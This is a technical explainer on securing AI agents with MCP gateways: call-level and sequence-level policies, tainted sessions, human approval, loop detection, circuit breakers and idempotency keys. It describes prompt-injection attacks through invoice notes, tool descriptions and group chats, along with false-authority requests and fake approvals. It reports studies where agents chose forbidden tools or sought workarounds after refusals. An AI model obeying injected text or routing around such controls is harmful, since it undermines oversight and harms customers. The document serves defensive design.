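6. The gateway adds the payment system's key, which the agent never holds.
7. The tool server runs the call, and the payment system sends the money.
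8. The gateway inspects the result before the model receives it.

The employee's role comes from the signed token, so injected text can't change it. The model supplies the invoice number and the amount, so the gateway has to check them on every call. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from AWS about its own gateway, recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor.

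The gateway still has to check each call after filtering the tool list, because it has no arguments to examine when the agent requests the list. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, Amazon's gateway therefore lists any tool that it would let the agent call in at least some circumstances. `issue_refund` would be on the billing agent's list, but the gateway would still refuse a refund of $250.

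The gateway can also check tool descriptions for changes. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server sign a record containing a hash of the tool's definition. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Before each call, a checking layer compares the current hash with the approved one. This would catch malicious instructions that the publisher of a currency converter adds after installation, but not ones that were already there when the company approved the tool.

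Some rules examine the text inside a call. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a user who is allowed to create tickets in Jira, a tool for tracking work, but whose new ticket contains a Social Security number. A gateway that checked only the user and the tool would allow the call, so it must also check the content to stop it.

If the gateway holds the payment key, the model can't leak it, because the key is never in the model's context. This also blocks the route the PocketOS agent took, which was to use a token it had found. But the gateway can't protect a second copy of the key that a developer has left in a settings file. The key can also still be misused through the gateway, which adds it to any call that passes the rules. A key with the employee's own limited rights is safer than one master key shared by all agents, because the payment system can then also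 check whether the call is allowed.

At the last step, the gateway can remove parts of a result that the agent doesn't need. For example, the billing agent doesn't need the customer's checkout note to refund a duplicate payment, so the gateway can delete the note from the result of `read_invoice`. Any instructions hidden in the note then never reach the model.

When a gateway refuses a call, giving the model a specific reason, such as "refunds over $200 are not allowed", makes a pointless retry less likely, though the model may still look for another way to finish the task. Amazon's gateway returns the refusal as a tool result marked as an error, with text explaining that a policy prevented the call.

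### A policy for the billing agent

A useful policy can be short. This one is in a simplified form that an employee could check:

```text
Refuse everything not listed below.

read_invoice
    allow if the invoice belongs to case.customer

issue_refund
    allow if the invoice belongs to case.customer
    and amount_usd is above 0 and no more than 200

send_email
    allow if the recipient is case.customer.email
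```

Here `case` is the support case the employee has open. The company's software supplies it, so the model can't change which customer the case concerns. `delete_record` isn't on the list, so the gateway hides it from the agent and refuses any call to it.

The rule for `read_invoice` protects other customers more than the rule for `send_email` does. In the invoice attack, the attacker posed as the customer, so the address on the case may be the attacker's own. If the agent could read every invoice, it could send other people's records to that address without breaking the email rule. The `read_invoice` rule prevents this by limiting which invoices the agent can read.

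Amazon's gateway uses a language called Cedar for such rules. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. The order of the rules makes no difference. An administrator can write a rule directly or describe it in English for a language model to translate into Cedar. The service was fully released on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

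Software can check Cedar rules for some kinds of mistakes before they take effect. For example, it can prove that a rule requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" will never permit anything. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The change looks stricter, but it makes the exception apply less often, so the gateway permits more discounts than before.

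Such analysis can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule below that text permits only amounts under $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The mistake is small and on the safe side, and testing values at the boundary would reveal it.

### Telling the model or removing the tool

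*Prompts Don't Protect*, from May 2026, tested how well a company could enforce the same rules by putting them in the model's instructions instead of running a gateway. The study used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some implied it, some falsely claimed authority, and some began with an innocent request and then moved to a forbidden one.

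Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received 71 to 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden, with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and an instruction that named the permitted ones and prohibited the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list.

| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | With written instruction | Behind the proxy |
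|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

False authority worked best on Haiku. In one task, Haiku was acting as a data analysis agent when someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asked for an urgent $5,000 refund, and it chose Stripe's refund tool. Across the 50 tasks of this kind, Haiku chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the instruction. On tasks that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool slightly more often with the instruction (58%) than without it (52%).

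The study probably makes written instructions look weaker than they are in normal use, because it forced the models to choose a tool every time, even when they should have declined. In a second experiment, the models were allowed not to call a tool, and 100 of the requests needed a tool outside the agent's role. With only the written instruction, Haiku called no tool for 99% of these requests, but it also completed fewer than a fifth of the legitimate ones. All three models are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

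The 0% figure doesn't depend on any of this, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. If it invents the name of a hidden tool, or copies one from injected text, the proxy refuses the call. The proxy's own processing took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

But the 0% covers only tools outside the agent's role. An agent can still do harm with the tools it has, and the invoice attack needs only `read_invoice` and `send_email`. The figure also holds only if nobody has stolen the key that signs the identity tokens or planted malicious text in a tool's description. If the billing agent passes the job to a second agent with wider permissions, the proxy applies the second agent's permissions.

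Removing a tool doesn't always stop the model from trying others. On the 100 requests that needed a forbidden tool, Llama called one of its permitted tools in 71% of cases behind the proxy and called nothing in the rest. Most such calls would probably fail or do nothing useful. The effect on legitimate work was mixed. Of 140 permitted requests, Llama completed 82.1% behind the proxy and 77.9% with the instruction, while Qwen completed 48.6% behind the proxy and 60.7% with the instruction. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls in this test, so the differences came from how the models chose among the tools they were shown.

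### Why checking calls one at a time isn't enough

The billing policy stops most of the invoice attack. The agent can't read other customers' invoices, send email to a new address or delete the record. But the attacker's note could still persuade the agent to refund $200 on invoice 4471 itself. The gateway would allow the refund because the invoice belongs to the right customer and the amount is within the limit, even though the employee had asked the agent only to check the invoice.

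The same refund would be fine if the employee had asked for it before the agent read anything a stranger wrote. Its place in the sequence makes it suspicious, and a rule that examines one call at a time can't take that into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before it. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but it also means the language can't describe sequences.

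Dogwood, which AWS released in August, adds rules that can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a hospital agent that can read patient records and send messages to outside systems. Once the agent has read a record, the gateway blocks it from sending messages to those systems for the rest of the session. The agent can still use the messaging tool in sessions where it hasn't accessed patient data.

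Other rules allow an action only after something else has happened. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a banking agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which prevents transfers to an account number that the model made up. A pair of rules can also make two actions mutually exclusive, so whichever comes first blocks the other.

For the billing agent, the company could split the invoice tool in two. `read_invoice` would return only the payments, dates and contact details, and a new tool, `read_note`, would return the customer's free text. A rule to block email after the agent has read a note would then look like this in Dogwood, with the long resource names left out:

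```text
forbid (principal, action == "send_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h "read_note"::request { eventResource: resource }
};
```

Amazon's gateway records a `request` event when it authorizes a call and a response event when the call succeeds. It records the response slightly after the call ends, so if the rule waited for a response, a very quick email request might arrive before the gateway had recorded that the agent read the note. A ban should therefore usually start with the request, whereas a requirement, such as a passed test before a software release, should wait for a successful response.

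These rules let a company control sequences of calls, but they have drawbacks. The gateway has to store each session's history, and checking a rule can take longer as the history grows. The software that finds contradictions in Cedar rules also can't analyse the parts that refer to earlier events, so the company is less able to prove that its policy is consistent.

### Tainted sessions

The rule about notes is a simple case of a wider method, in which the gateway marks a session as tainted when untrusted content enters it and applies stricter rules from then on. Willison reports the principle behind this method from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should never be able to trigger a consequential action.

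*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) defines how the mark spreads. A result is untrusted if it comes from one of a listed set of tools, or if any input used to produce it was untrusted:

untrusted(result) = listed(tool) or untrusted(input₁) or untrusted(input₂) or …

If the agent reads the note and then asks another tool to translate it, the translation is untrusted too. The same design keeps a separate list of the untrusted material that has entered each agent's context, so it can block a critical call even when none of the call's arguments came from that material. If one agent sends a message to another through the checking layer, any untrusted mark on the message goes with it.

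Marking the whole context is necessary because a model can act on a text without copying it. For example, the note might tell the agent to refund the largest amount allowed. The resulting call would contain only "4471" and "200", and neither value needs to come from the note, so a check that compared the arguments with the note would find no match.

The disadvantage is that almost everything a useful agent reads contains text that a stranger wrote. If every invoice includes a note and every note taints the session, the billing agent can never issue a refund on its own. Splitting the tool solves this for most tasks, because a date or an amount can't contain an instruction. The gateway should still check the remaining text fields, since an attacker could put instructions in a name field.

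A finer method, proposed in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, is to label each piece of data with the server it came from and refuse a call if an argument is more sensitive than the receiving server may handle. The billing agent could then send an invoice total to the accounting system but not to a currency converter run by an unknown third party. This interrupts less work than tainting the session, but the gateway must trace each argument to its source, which is hard once the model has summarized or reworded the data.

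A company also has to decide which combinations to forbid. Willison's three conditions for data theft, which are private data, untrusted content and outside communication, leave out harm that stays inside the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is broader. It recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of these:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
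- It changes something or communicates externally.

Because the third item includes any change, Meta's rule covers a fraudulent refund or a deleted record as well as a leak. The billing agent has all three. A gateway could apply the rule as the session develops, rather than permanently removing a tool:

| What has happened in the session | `read_note` | `read_invoice` | `issue_refund` and `send_email` |
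|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent has read an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent has read an invoice and its note | Allowed | Allowed | A person must approve |
| The agent has read an invoice and sent a refund | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

In the last row, the gateway blocks the agent from reading the note because that would complete the set of three. The refund has already happened, but the agent could still issue another one.

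After each event, the gateway should keep the agent's permissions the same or reduce them. The note stays in the context, so nothing the agent does later should restore permissions the gateway has withdrawn. A person can still approve a single call, and a new session can start with full permissions if its context is empty. If the software carries a summary of the old conversation into the new session, it has to carry the taint as well.

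AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) also suggests tightening an agent's permissions when it has been working without human engagement. For example, an agent left alone overnight might still be able to read invoices but not issue refunds until an employee returns.

### Who defines the session?

A gateway can enforce rules about sequences only if it can identify which calls belong together, and the July version of MCP no longer provides that information. Amazon's gateway requires the customer's software to send a session ID with every request. If the ID is missing and the policy includes a rule that depends on earlier calls, the gateway returns an error.

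AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller chooses the ID and that a new ID starts an empty history. If the billing agent could choose its own ID, injected text might tell it to switch to a new one after reading the note, and the taint would disappear. The code around the model should therefore set the ID where the model can't change it. Within Amazon's chain of services, a signed token carries the ID from one step to the next so nothing in between can alter it.

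Rules about history also depend on how much a session covers. AWS recommends a new session ID for each conversation. These rules have no effect if every request gets a new ID, and if one ID covers all of an employee's work, a single suspicious note in the morning could restrict the agent for the rest of the day.

A rule can also fail in long sessions, because it can refer only to events from the past 24 hours, while a session stays open until it has been idle for 24 hours. An agent that worked continuously for more than a day could regain permission to send email while the note was still in its context. Starting a new conversation at least once a day would avoid this.

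### A live test of a detector and a policy gate

In May 2026, a research team published one of the more realistic tests of such controls. The team ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, code repositories and a cryptocurrency wallet, all under the researchers' control. They attacked it through seven channels, presenting the malicious text in 12 ways. The attacks had five harmful goals, including emailing private files to an outsider, switching off the firewall and sending cryptocurrency.

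Without the defence, attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of the 169 cases, depending on the model. A language model classified an attack as successful if the agent followed the malicious instructions or took concrete steps toward doing so.

| Model | All cases | Email | Local documents | Group chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 12% | 100% |
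| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 34% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 30% | 100% |

Group chat accounted for only 15 cases per model, but all of them succeeded. The team traced this to OpenClaw, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same "user" label as messages from the agent's owner, so the models had little basis for telling them apart. Correct labels might fix this, but a better model would not.

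The defence had two layers. The first was a detector that searched incoming text for six kinds of pattern, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority and hidden text. The second was a policy gate that checked each tool call before it ran, then allowed it, sent it to a person for approval or blocked it. If several rules applied, the gate applied the strictest. It based each decision on the detector's findings, the call's arguments and the session's history. For instance, if the agent had already opened something sensitive, a call that could move data elsewhere needed a person's approval.

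The team added seven rules for this setup, including ones for wallet files, firewall settings and outgoing email. With both layers active, no attack on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. To measure the inconvenience, the team ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the agent made 899 tool calls. The gate sent eight of them (0.89%) to a person and blocked one (0.11%).

These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers tested the layers only together, so we can't say how much each contributed or what drawbacks each had. They wrote the seven rules with these attacks in mind, and the rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. A company that needs its agent to send email all day would see far more interruptions. Some rules send a suspicious call to a person instead of refusing it, so in real use the protection depends on that person saying no.

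The policy gate is probably more dependable than a detector, because rewording an attack doesn't change the payment or deletion that the attacker needs. Detectors alone have failed against attackers who adapt. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a filter blocked all 80 attacks in tool descriptions but missed instructions hidden in a tool's name.

### When should a person approve a call?

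An employee can catch mistakes that the rules miss, such as refunding the wrong customer or repeating a refund that a colleague has already made by phone.

Approval only works if the request gives the employee enough detail to judge the call. "Allow `issue_refund`?" is nearly useless, while "Refund $60 to Maria Lopez for invoice 4417?" gives them a chance to notice a wrong name or number. The gateway should build the request from the call's actual arguments and the company's records, because if the model writes it, injected text can influence how the call is described.

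Frequent approval requests make people careless. If a reviewer gets 200 refund requests a day and one a month is fraudulent, they will approve thousands of legitimate refunds for each bad one and will soon be clicking without reading. AWS calls this approval fatigue and argues that companies should keep human approval as a safety net rather than the main control, though its post gives no figures for how quickly attention declines.

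One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Lee and colleagues sort tools into three risk levels and ask the user only at the highest. In the live OpenClaw test, a person would have received eight requests across 123 tasks, compared with 899 if every tool call had needed approval. The billing company could allow small refunds automatically and ask about larger ones, or about any refund after the agent has read a note.

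An attacker can also fake an approval. In the OpenClaw test, one kind of attack included a made-up list of reviewers who had agreed to the action, and another claimed that the user had approved it before the conversation was shortened. The gateway should therefore accept an approval only from its own records, never from text in the conversation.

The record should also match one particular call. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. Without that match, an employee's approval of a $60 refund could let the agent issue one for $200.

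AWS also shows how to make an approval valid for only one completed transfer. However, the rule counts a transfer as complete only when the tool returns successfully. If the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the approval would still look unused and the gateway would allow a second payment. Allowing only one request per approval would prevent this, but an employee would then have to approve again whenever the first attempt had really failed.

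### What current gateways offer

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway has most of the controls in this section, with some limits that its documentation makes clear:

| Control | What AgentCore offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filtering | Hides tools that the policy would always refuse | Covers tools but not MCP prompts or resources |
| Argument rules | Cedar rules on the caller's identity and the call's values | Someone has to write the right rule |
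| Sequence rules | Dogwood rules on earlier calls and results | At most 25 per policy engine, looking back no more than 24 hours |
| Content checks | Detectors for such things as sensitive information | A score, so some errors in both directions |
| Human approval | Rules that require an earlier approval | The company has to supply the approval step |

The first limit could let an attack through, because MCP servers can offer resources, such as documents, as well as tools, and AWS states that the gateway always allows agents to read these resources. A poisoned document could therefore reach the model without any policy check. It would presumably not taint the session either, because the history that Dogwood rules use consists of tool calls. Other products may have similar gaps. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing defences across six parts of an MCP system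 and found that most protect tools, while the host application, the network connection and the supply of third-party servers get much less attention.

Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that, for content checks, a detector scores each request from 0 to 1 and the rule compares the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate calls. A company can test a policy first, because AgentCore can record what the policy would have decided without enforcing it.

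In AWS's share-selling example, the approval step is a tool call that returns "approved". If the agent can call that tool and get approval without a person answering, the rule adds no protection. The tool has to wait for a person to answer through a channel that the agent can't use.

Intercept, a proxy from the company PolicyLayer, has simpler controls. According to PolicyLayer's *policy_list*, a rule can allow a tool, refuse it, check its arguments or limit how often an agent calls it in one session. A refusal can include a reason for the agent to read.

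The same page describes read-only tools as generally safe to allow by default. This is reasonable for the policy-listing tool it discusses and for preventing accidental deletions, but it is poor advice for an agent that can also send data out, because both the attacker's note and the other customers' records enter the context through read-only calls.

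## How does a gateway recognise and break a loop?

A gateway can recognise a loop by comparing each tool call with earlier ones and checking whether the calls are changing anything. It breaks the loop by refusing further calls. The refusal has to look final, because a client or model that mistakes it for a temporary fault will try again.

### Slowing the loop down

A rate limit restricts how many calls an agent can make in a given time, without checking whether they repeat. A common version is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens, which here are permits for one call each and have nothing to do with the tokens a model processes. Each call uses one, and the gateway adds *r* new ones a minute until the bucket is full. In *T* minutes, an agent can use the *b* tokens it started with plus the *rT* that arrive, so the most calls it can make is:

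*b* + *rT*

Suppose the billing agent's bucket holds five tokens and gains one a minute, and the agent is stuck issuing $200 refunds:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most refunds | Most money |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 15 | $3,000 |
| 1 hour | 65 | $13,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,445 | $289,000 |

The limit buys time for a person or another control to act, but it doesn't cap the total.

When the bucket is empty, the gateway can refuse a call or make it wait. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that makes model calls wait. Waiting gives the model no error to react to, but it is risky for payments. If a client requests a refund, gives up after ten seconds and tries again, the gateway may later send both refunds. The gateway should therefore discard a waiting call when the client disconnects.

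### Recognising a repeated call

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a loop detector in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent:

1. Before running a tool call, OpenDev computes a call fingerprint, which is a hash of the tool's name and arguments.
2. It adds the fingerprint to a list of the last 20.
3. If any fingerprint appears three times, OpenDev skips the call and adds a warning to the conversation, suggesting a different approach.
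4. If the same fingerprint appears again after the warning, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop.

The pause is there because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt in execution. OpenDev's detector runs inside the agent, but a gateway could use the same method. The rule would work well on some patterns and badly on others:

| Pattern | Example | Result |
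|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The same refund again and again | Skips the third call, after two have run |
| Changing timestamp | The same refund with a new `requested_at` value each time | Never finds a match |
| Two alternating calls | `read_invoice`, `issue_refund`, `read_invoice` and so on | Skips the fifth call, after two refunds |
| Legitimate polling | Checking every minute whether a payment has settled | Skips the third check, which is a false alarm |

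Three repetitions is a reasonable threshold for a coding agent that keeps rereading a file, but it is too high for refunds, because the second call pays the customer a second time. A gateway can set a separate threshold for each tool, allowing several identical reads but holding the second identical refund. It also has to account for the client's own retries, which reach the gateway as separate calls.

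To recognise repeated calls whose timestamps differ, the gateway can remove fields that don't affect what the call does before it computes the hash. If it removes too much, it can mistake different calls for repeats. Without the invoice number, for example, every $60 refund would have the same hash.

The window also limits how long a loop the detector can catch. If an agent cycles through *k* different calls, the first one appears for the third time at call 2*k* + 1. With a window of 20, the detector catches cycles of up to nine calls. In a cycle of ten, the first copy has left the window by the 21st call, so the count never reaches three.

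Comparing results as well as calls reduces false alarms. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop only when the same call returns the same result. The paper tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on simulated tasks in which software summarized the agent's growing history. In 39.2% of the tasks, the agent repeated at least one call and got a new result. A rule that compared only calls could have stopped useful work.

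Comparing results doesn't fully solve the polling problem, because a payment that hasn't settled returns "pending" each time. The gateway needs a separate rule for polling tools, such as one check a minute for up to half an hour. Comparing results would also miss repeated refunds, since each successful refund returns a new confirmation number. It is better to compare results for reads and ignore them for writes.

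A gateway could also look for near-duplicate calls, but this would interrupt a lot of good work. Near-duplicates appeared in 77.9% of the tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests. When the agent had its full history, they were more common in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed.

The gateway keeps its list of calls when the agent's history is shortened, which gives it one advantage over the model. In 300 reconstructed histories, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest completed call 3.3% of the time when the record of that call was present and 48.8% of the time when the researchers removed it.

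Blocking a repeat doesn't stop the model from requesting it. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks in which a loop ran fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the model still requested a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and used slightly more tokens. A gateway like this protects the payment system, but the model's repeated requests still cost money. Training the model on its own loops reduced the share of tasks with repeat requests to 13.6%, but many companies can't retrain the model they use.

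A message is sometimes enough to break a loop. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, reports that a prompt to stop and summarize ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two ran until they reached the cap on calls, as did every run with a simulated model built to ignore the prompt, however many times the software sent it.

### Checking for progress outside the agent

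The gateway can also check whether the calls are achieving anything. For the $60 refund, it would query the payment system to see whether the duplicate payment has been returned.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether an action has already taken effect before retrying it. For each action, a developer writes a condition that should hold afterwards. If the reply is unclear, the wrapper reads the outside system and retries only if the condition is false. The check can also return "unknown" for systems that may not have updated yet. The condition has to test the details, because an invoice record can exist but lack its amount. The wrapper reduced duplicate actions in two simulated tasks, both with the same small Gemini model.

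A gateway could apply the same idea to a whole run by tracking the facts the task is supposed to change and stopping the agent after, say, ten calls that leave them unchanged. This would catch an agent that retries a failing refund with a new timestamp or a reworded reason each time. It might also have caught the accounting agent that made 15,000 calls, if the number of unresolved ledger entries never fell.

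The check has to measure progress towards the goal, because an agent can be active without getting any closer to it. In the *OverServe* attack, the status tool's reports of new updates were accurate, so a check for any change would have let the agent continue. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the malicious server returned false reports of progress. The gateway should therefore measure progress using data from a system the attacker can't control. It should also stop the agent when the goal is reached, since a second refund would change the customer's balance again and the check could count that as progress. The main drawback is that someone has to write a condition for each kind of task, and open-ended work such as research may not have a suitable one.

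### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker counts failures instead of repeated calls. The one in Agyemang and colleagues' proxy protects a model provider, but a gateway could put the same design in front of a payment system. It has three states:

- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker records which ones fail.
- **Open:** If at least half of a minimum of 20 requests have failed, the breaker refuses every new call immediately.
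- **Half-open:** After ten seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

During an outage, the payment system would receive about one request every ten seconds instead of every retry. But that still allows up to 360 trial calls an hour, so a circuit breaker alone doesn't end a loop caused by a permanent fault.

Permanent faults seem to be common. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of MCP servers. Of the faults with a clear duration, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they would recur until someone fixed them, and fewer than 1% were brief. People are more likely to report a lasting fault, so the true share of permanent faults is probably lower. Still, after a few failed trials,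 the gateway should keep the breaker open and alert a person.

The choice of trial call also matters. If it is a refund, the refund may go through but its confirmation may be lost, and the breaker would record another failure. A read-only call is safer, but reading invoices may work while payments are still down.

A breaker also needs a rule for which failures to count together:

| Count failures by | Works well for | Main problem |
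|---|---|---|
| Tool | An outage, because every agent stops at once | One agent's bad requests can block the tool for everyone |
| Agent | A faulty agent that fails with several tools | One bad task can block the agent's other work |
| Session | A single confused run | Each session has to discover an outage for itself |

If each session's breaker opens after five failures and 100 sessions are active, the payment system could receive 500 failed calls before every breaker opens. Counting a tool's failures across all sessions avoids this, but an attacker could then send invalid refunds until the breaker blocked the tool for the whole company. A gateway can keep both counts, with timeouts and server errors counting against the tool and invalid requests counting only against the session. None of these breakers would open if the repeated refunds kept succeeding.

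Agyemang and colleagues' proxy also retries failed model calls without telling the agent, and in their tests this prevented more failures than any other feature. But hidden retries are harmful for tools that change things, such as by charging a card or sending an email. In tests of such actions in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), hidden retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A gateway that handles both model calls and calls to these tools therefore needs separate retry settings for each.

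### One key for each refund

If every retry carries the same idempotency key, the payment system issues the refund only once and returns the original result for the repeats. Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the rest of the request has changed.

Li tested keys with recent models in a simulation of six services. When a confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action only 0.5% of the time. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action 56% of the time. In tests with four of the models, letting every tool that changes something accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

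The key has to stay the same across retries, and whether it does depends on how the software creates it. Mansoor and colleagues hash the agent's ID, the type of action, its arguments and the current time period. This works if the client resends an identical request within the same period. But if the model rewords the reason for a refund from "duplicate payment" to "customer charged twice", the hash changes and the payment system treats the request as a new refund. The hash also changes if the retry falls in the next time period or a different agent takes over.

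The key should identify the business operation instead. If the duplicate payment has the number 8823, the key could be `refund:payment-8823`. The company's software would create the key when the employee makes the request, and the gateway would attach it where the model can't change it. A key based only on the invoice would be too broad, because a customer who paid the same invoice three times is owed two refunds, and the payment system would block the second.

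If the model has reworded the reason, the gateway should resend the original request, because a system that follows Stripe's rule would reject the new wording. If the amount has changed, the gateway should ask the employee which amount is right.

Letting the model choose the key is less reliable. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an unnecessary extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right all 40 times.

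For tools that don't accept keys, the gateway can record a call before sending it and refuse any repeat until the outcome is known. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dispatch reservation. It prevents a second refund through the gateway, but if the first request never arrived, the customer has to wait until someone finds out.

### Refusals that don't invite another attempt

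When the breaker in Agyemang and colleagues' proxy is open, the proxy returns error code 503 (service temporarily unavailable) with a time to try again. That reply suits an outage, but it is wrong for a refund that breaks a company rule, because trying again cannot succeed. If the model attempted the refund three times and the client sent each attempt three times, the gateway would refuse nine calls. If the gateway also counts its own refusals as failures, they could open the breaker for other agents.

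Client code can misread even an accurate message. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, Joshi (2026) describes software that kept retrying after it received the message "Weekly limit, try again in two days", because the message matched a phrase it used to recognise short rate limits. A gateway should therefore say whether a retry is allowed both in the text for the model and in a separate field that code can read.

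If the model requests a $250 refund, the gateway could return either of these:

```text
GENERIC ERROR
Refund failed. Please try again later.

FINAL REFUSAL
Refused by the company's refund policy.
The payment system did not receive this request.
Reason: $250 is above the $200 limit.
Retry allowed: no
Next step: tell the employee that a manager must issue this refund.
```

The final refusal makes clear that no money has moved, so the model has no reason to check or retry. It also gives the model a permitted next step. Without one, the model might split the refund into two refunds of $200 and $50, which a limit on single refunds would allow.

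Tests suggest that telling an agent why a call was refused helps, but not enough to rely on. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on customer-service tasks with a checker that blocked forbidden calls. The checker blocked 719 calls when its messages included the broken rule and a hint, compared with 983 when they stated only that the call had not run. Agents corrected 48 blocked actions with the hints, up from 34 without them. Four of the models completed more tasks with the hints, but the largest completed fewer.

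Refusing a request with no message is no better than refusing it with a generic one. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared types of refusal in 70 attack cases. After a first refusal, agents triggered at least one more refusal in 70% of cases when given a generic message and 77% when given no message. A structured explanation helped more agents finish the user's task without weakening security.

A tool's refusal has little effect on some of the strongest models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned an explanation when it had no suitable answer. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. Answering without evidence is different from repeating a refund,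 but the result is a good reason for a gateway to back every refusal with a hard limit.

A reassuring message can cause harm. One of Li's safeguards included a message saying that the safeguard would check before any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help less often when the first request was still in transit, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the check couldn't detect that request either. A gateway should promise a check only if the check can determine whether a retry would create a duplicate.

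The gateway could also suggest a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a similar call that the rules allow, and it found one for 88 of 252 calls blocked because of their arguments. They tested it only on recorded refusals. A permitted call isn't always the right one, since changing the $250 refund to $200 would satisfy the rule but underpay the customer.

### Which thresholds have evidence behind them?

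Most published thresholds are defaults that developers chose for their own software. Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats an agent as stuck after the same call returns the same result four times in a row. *ReTreVal* (2026) describes a system for solving reasoning problems, which stops after two matching calls in a row or three consecutive errors. The system compares only the tool's name and the first 80 characters of the input, so two long requests that differ only after that point would match.

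| Rule | Threshold | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev: same call among the last 20 | 3 | Developer's default |
| OpenHands: same call and result in a row | 4 | Developer's default |
| *ReTreVal*: matching calls in a row | 2 | Developers' default |
| Agyemang and colleagues: circuit breaker | Half of 20 requests, then 10 seconds | Tests of the proxy, not of these settings |
| Chen and colleagues: exact repeat | 1 earlier call | Measured with one small model |
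| Li: wait before checking and retrying | 120 seconds | Measured with a known delay of 90 seconds |

The measured results depend on the delay. With the 90-second delay, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of Li's runs, while waiting 60 seconds did so in only 43%. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs.

A company can test a threshold on its own records before enforcing it. If employees' ordinary requests in the billing agent's logs often involve three identical invoice reads but never two refunds of the same payment, the gateway can safely be much stricter about refunds than about reads.

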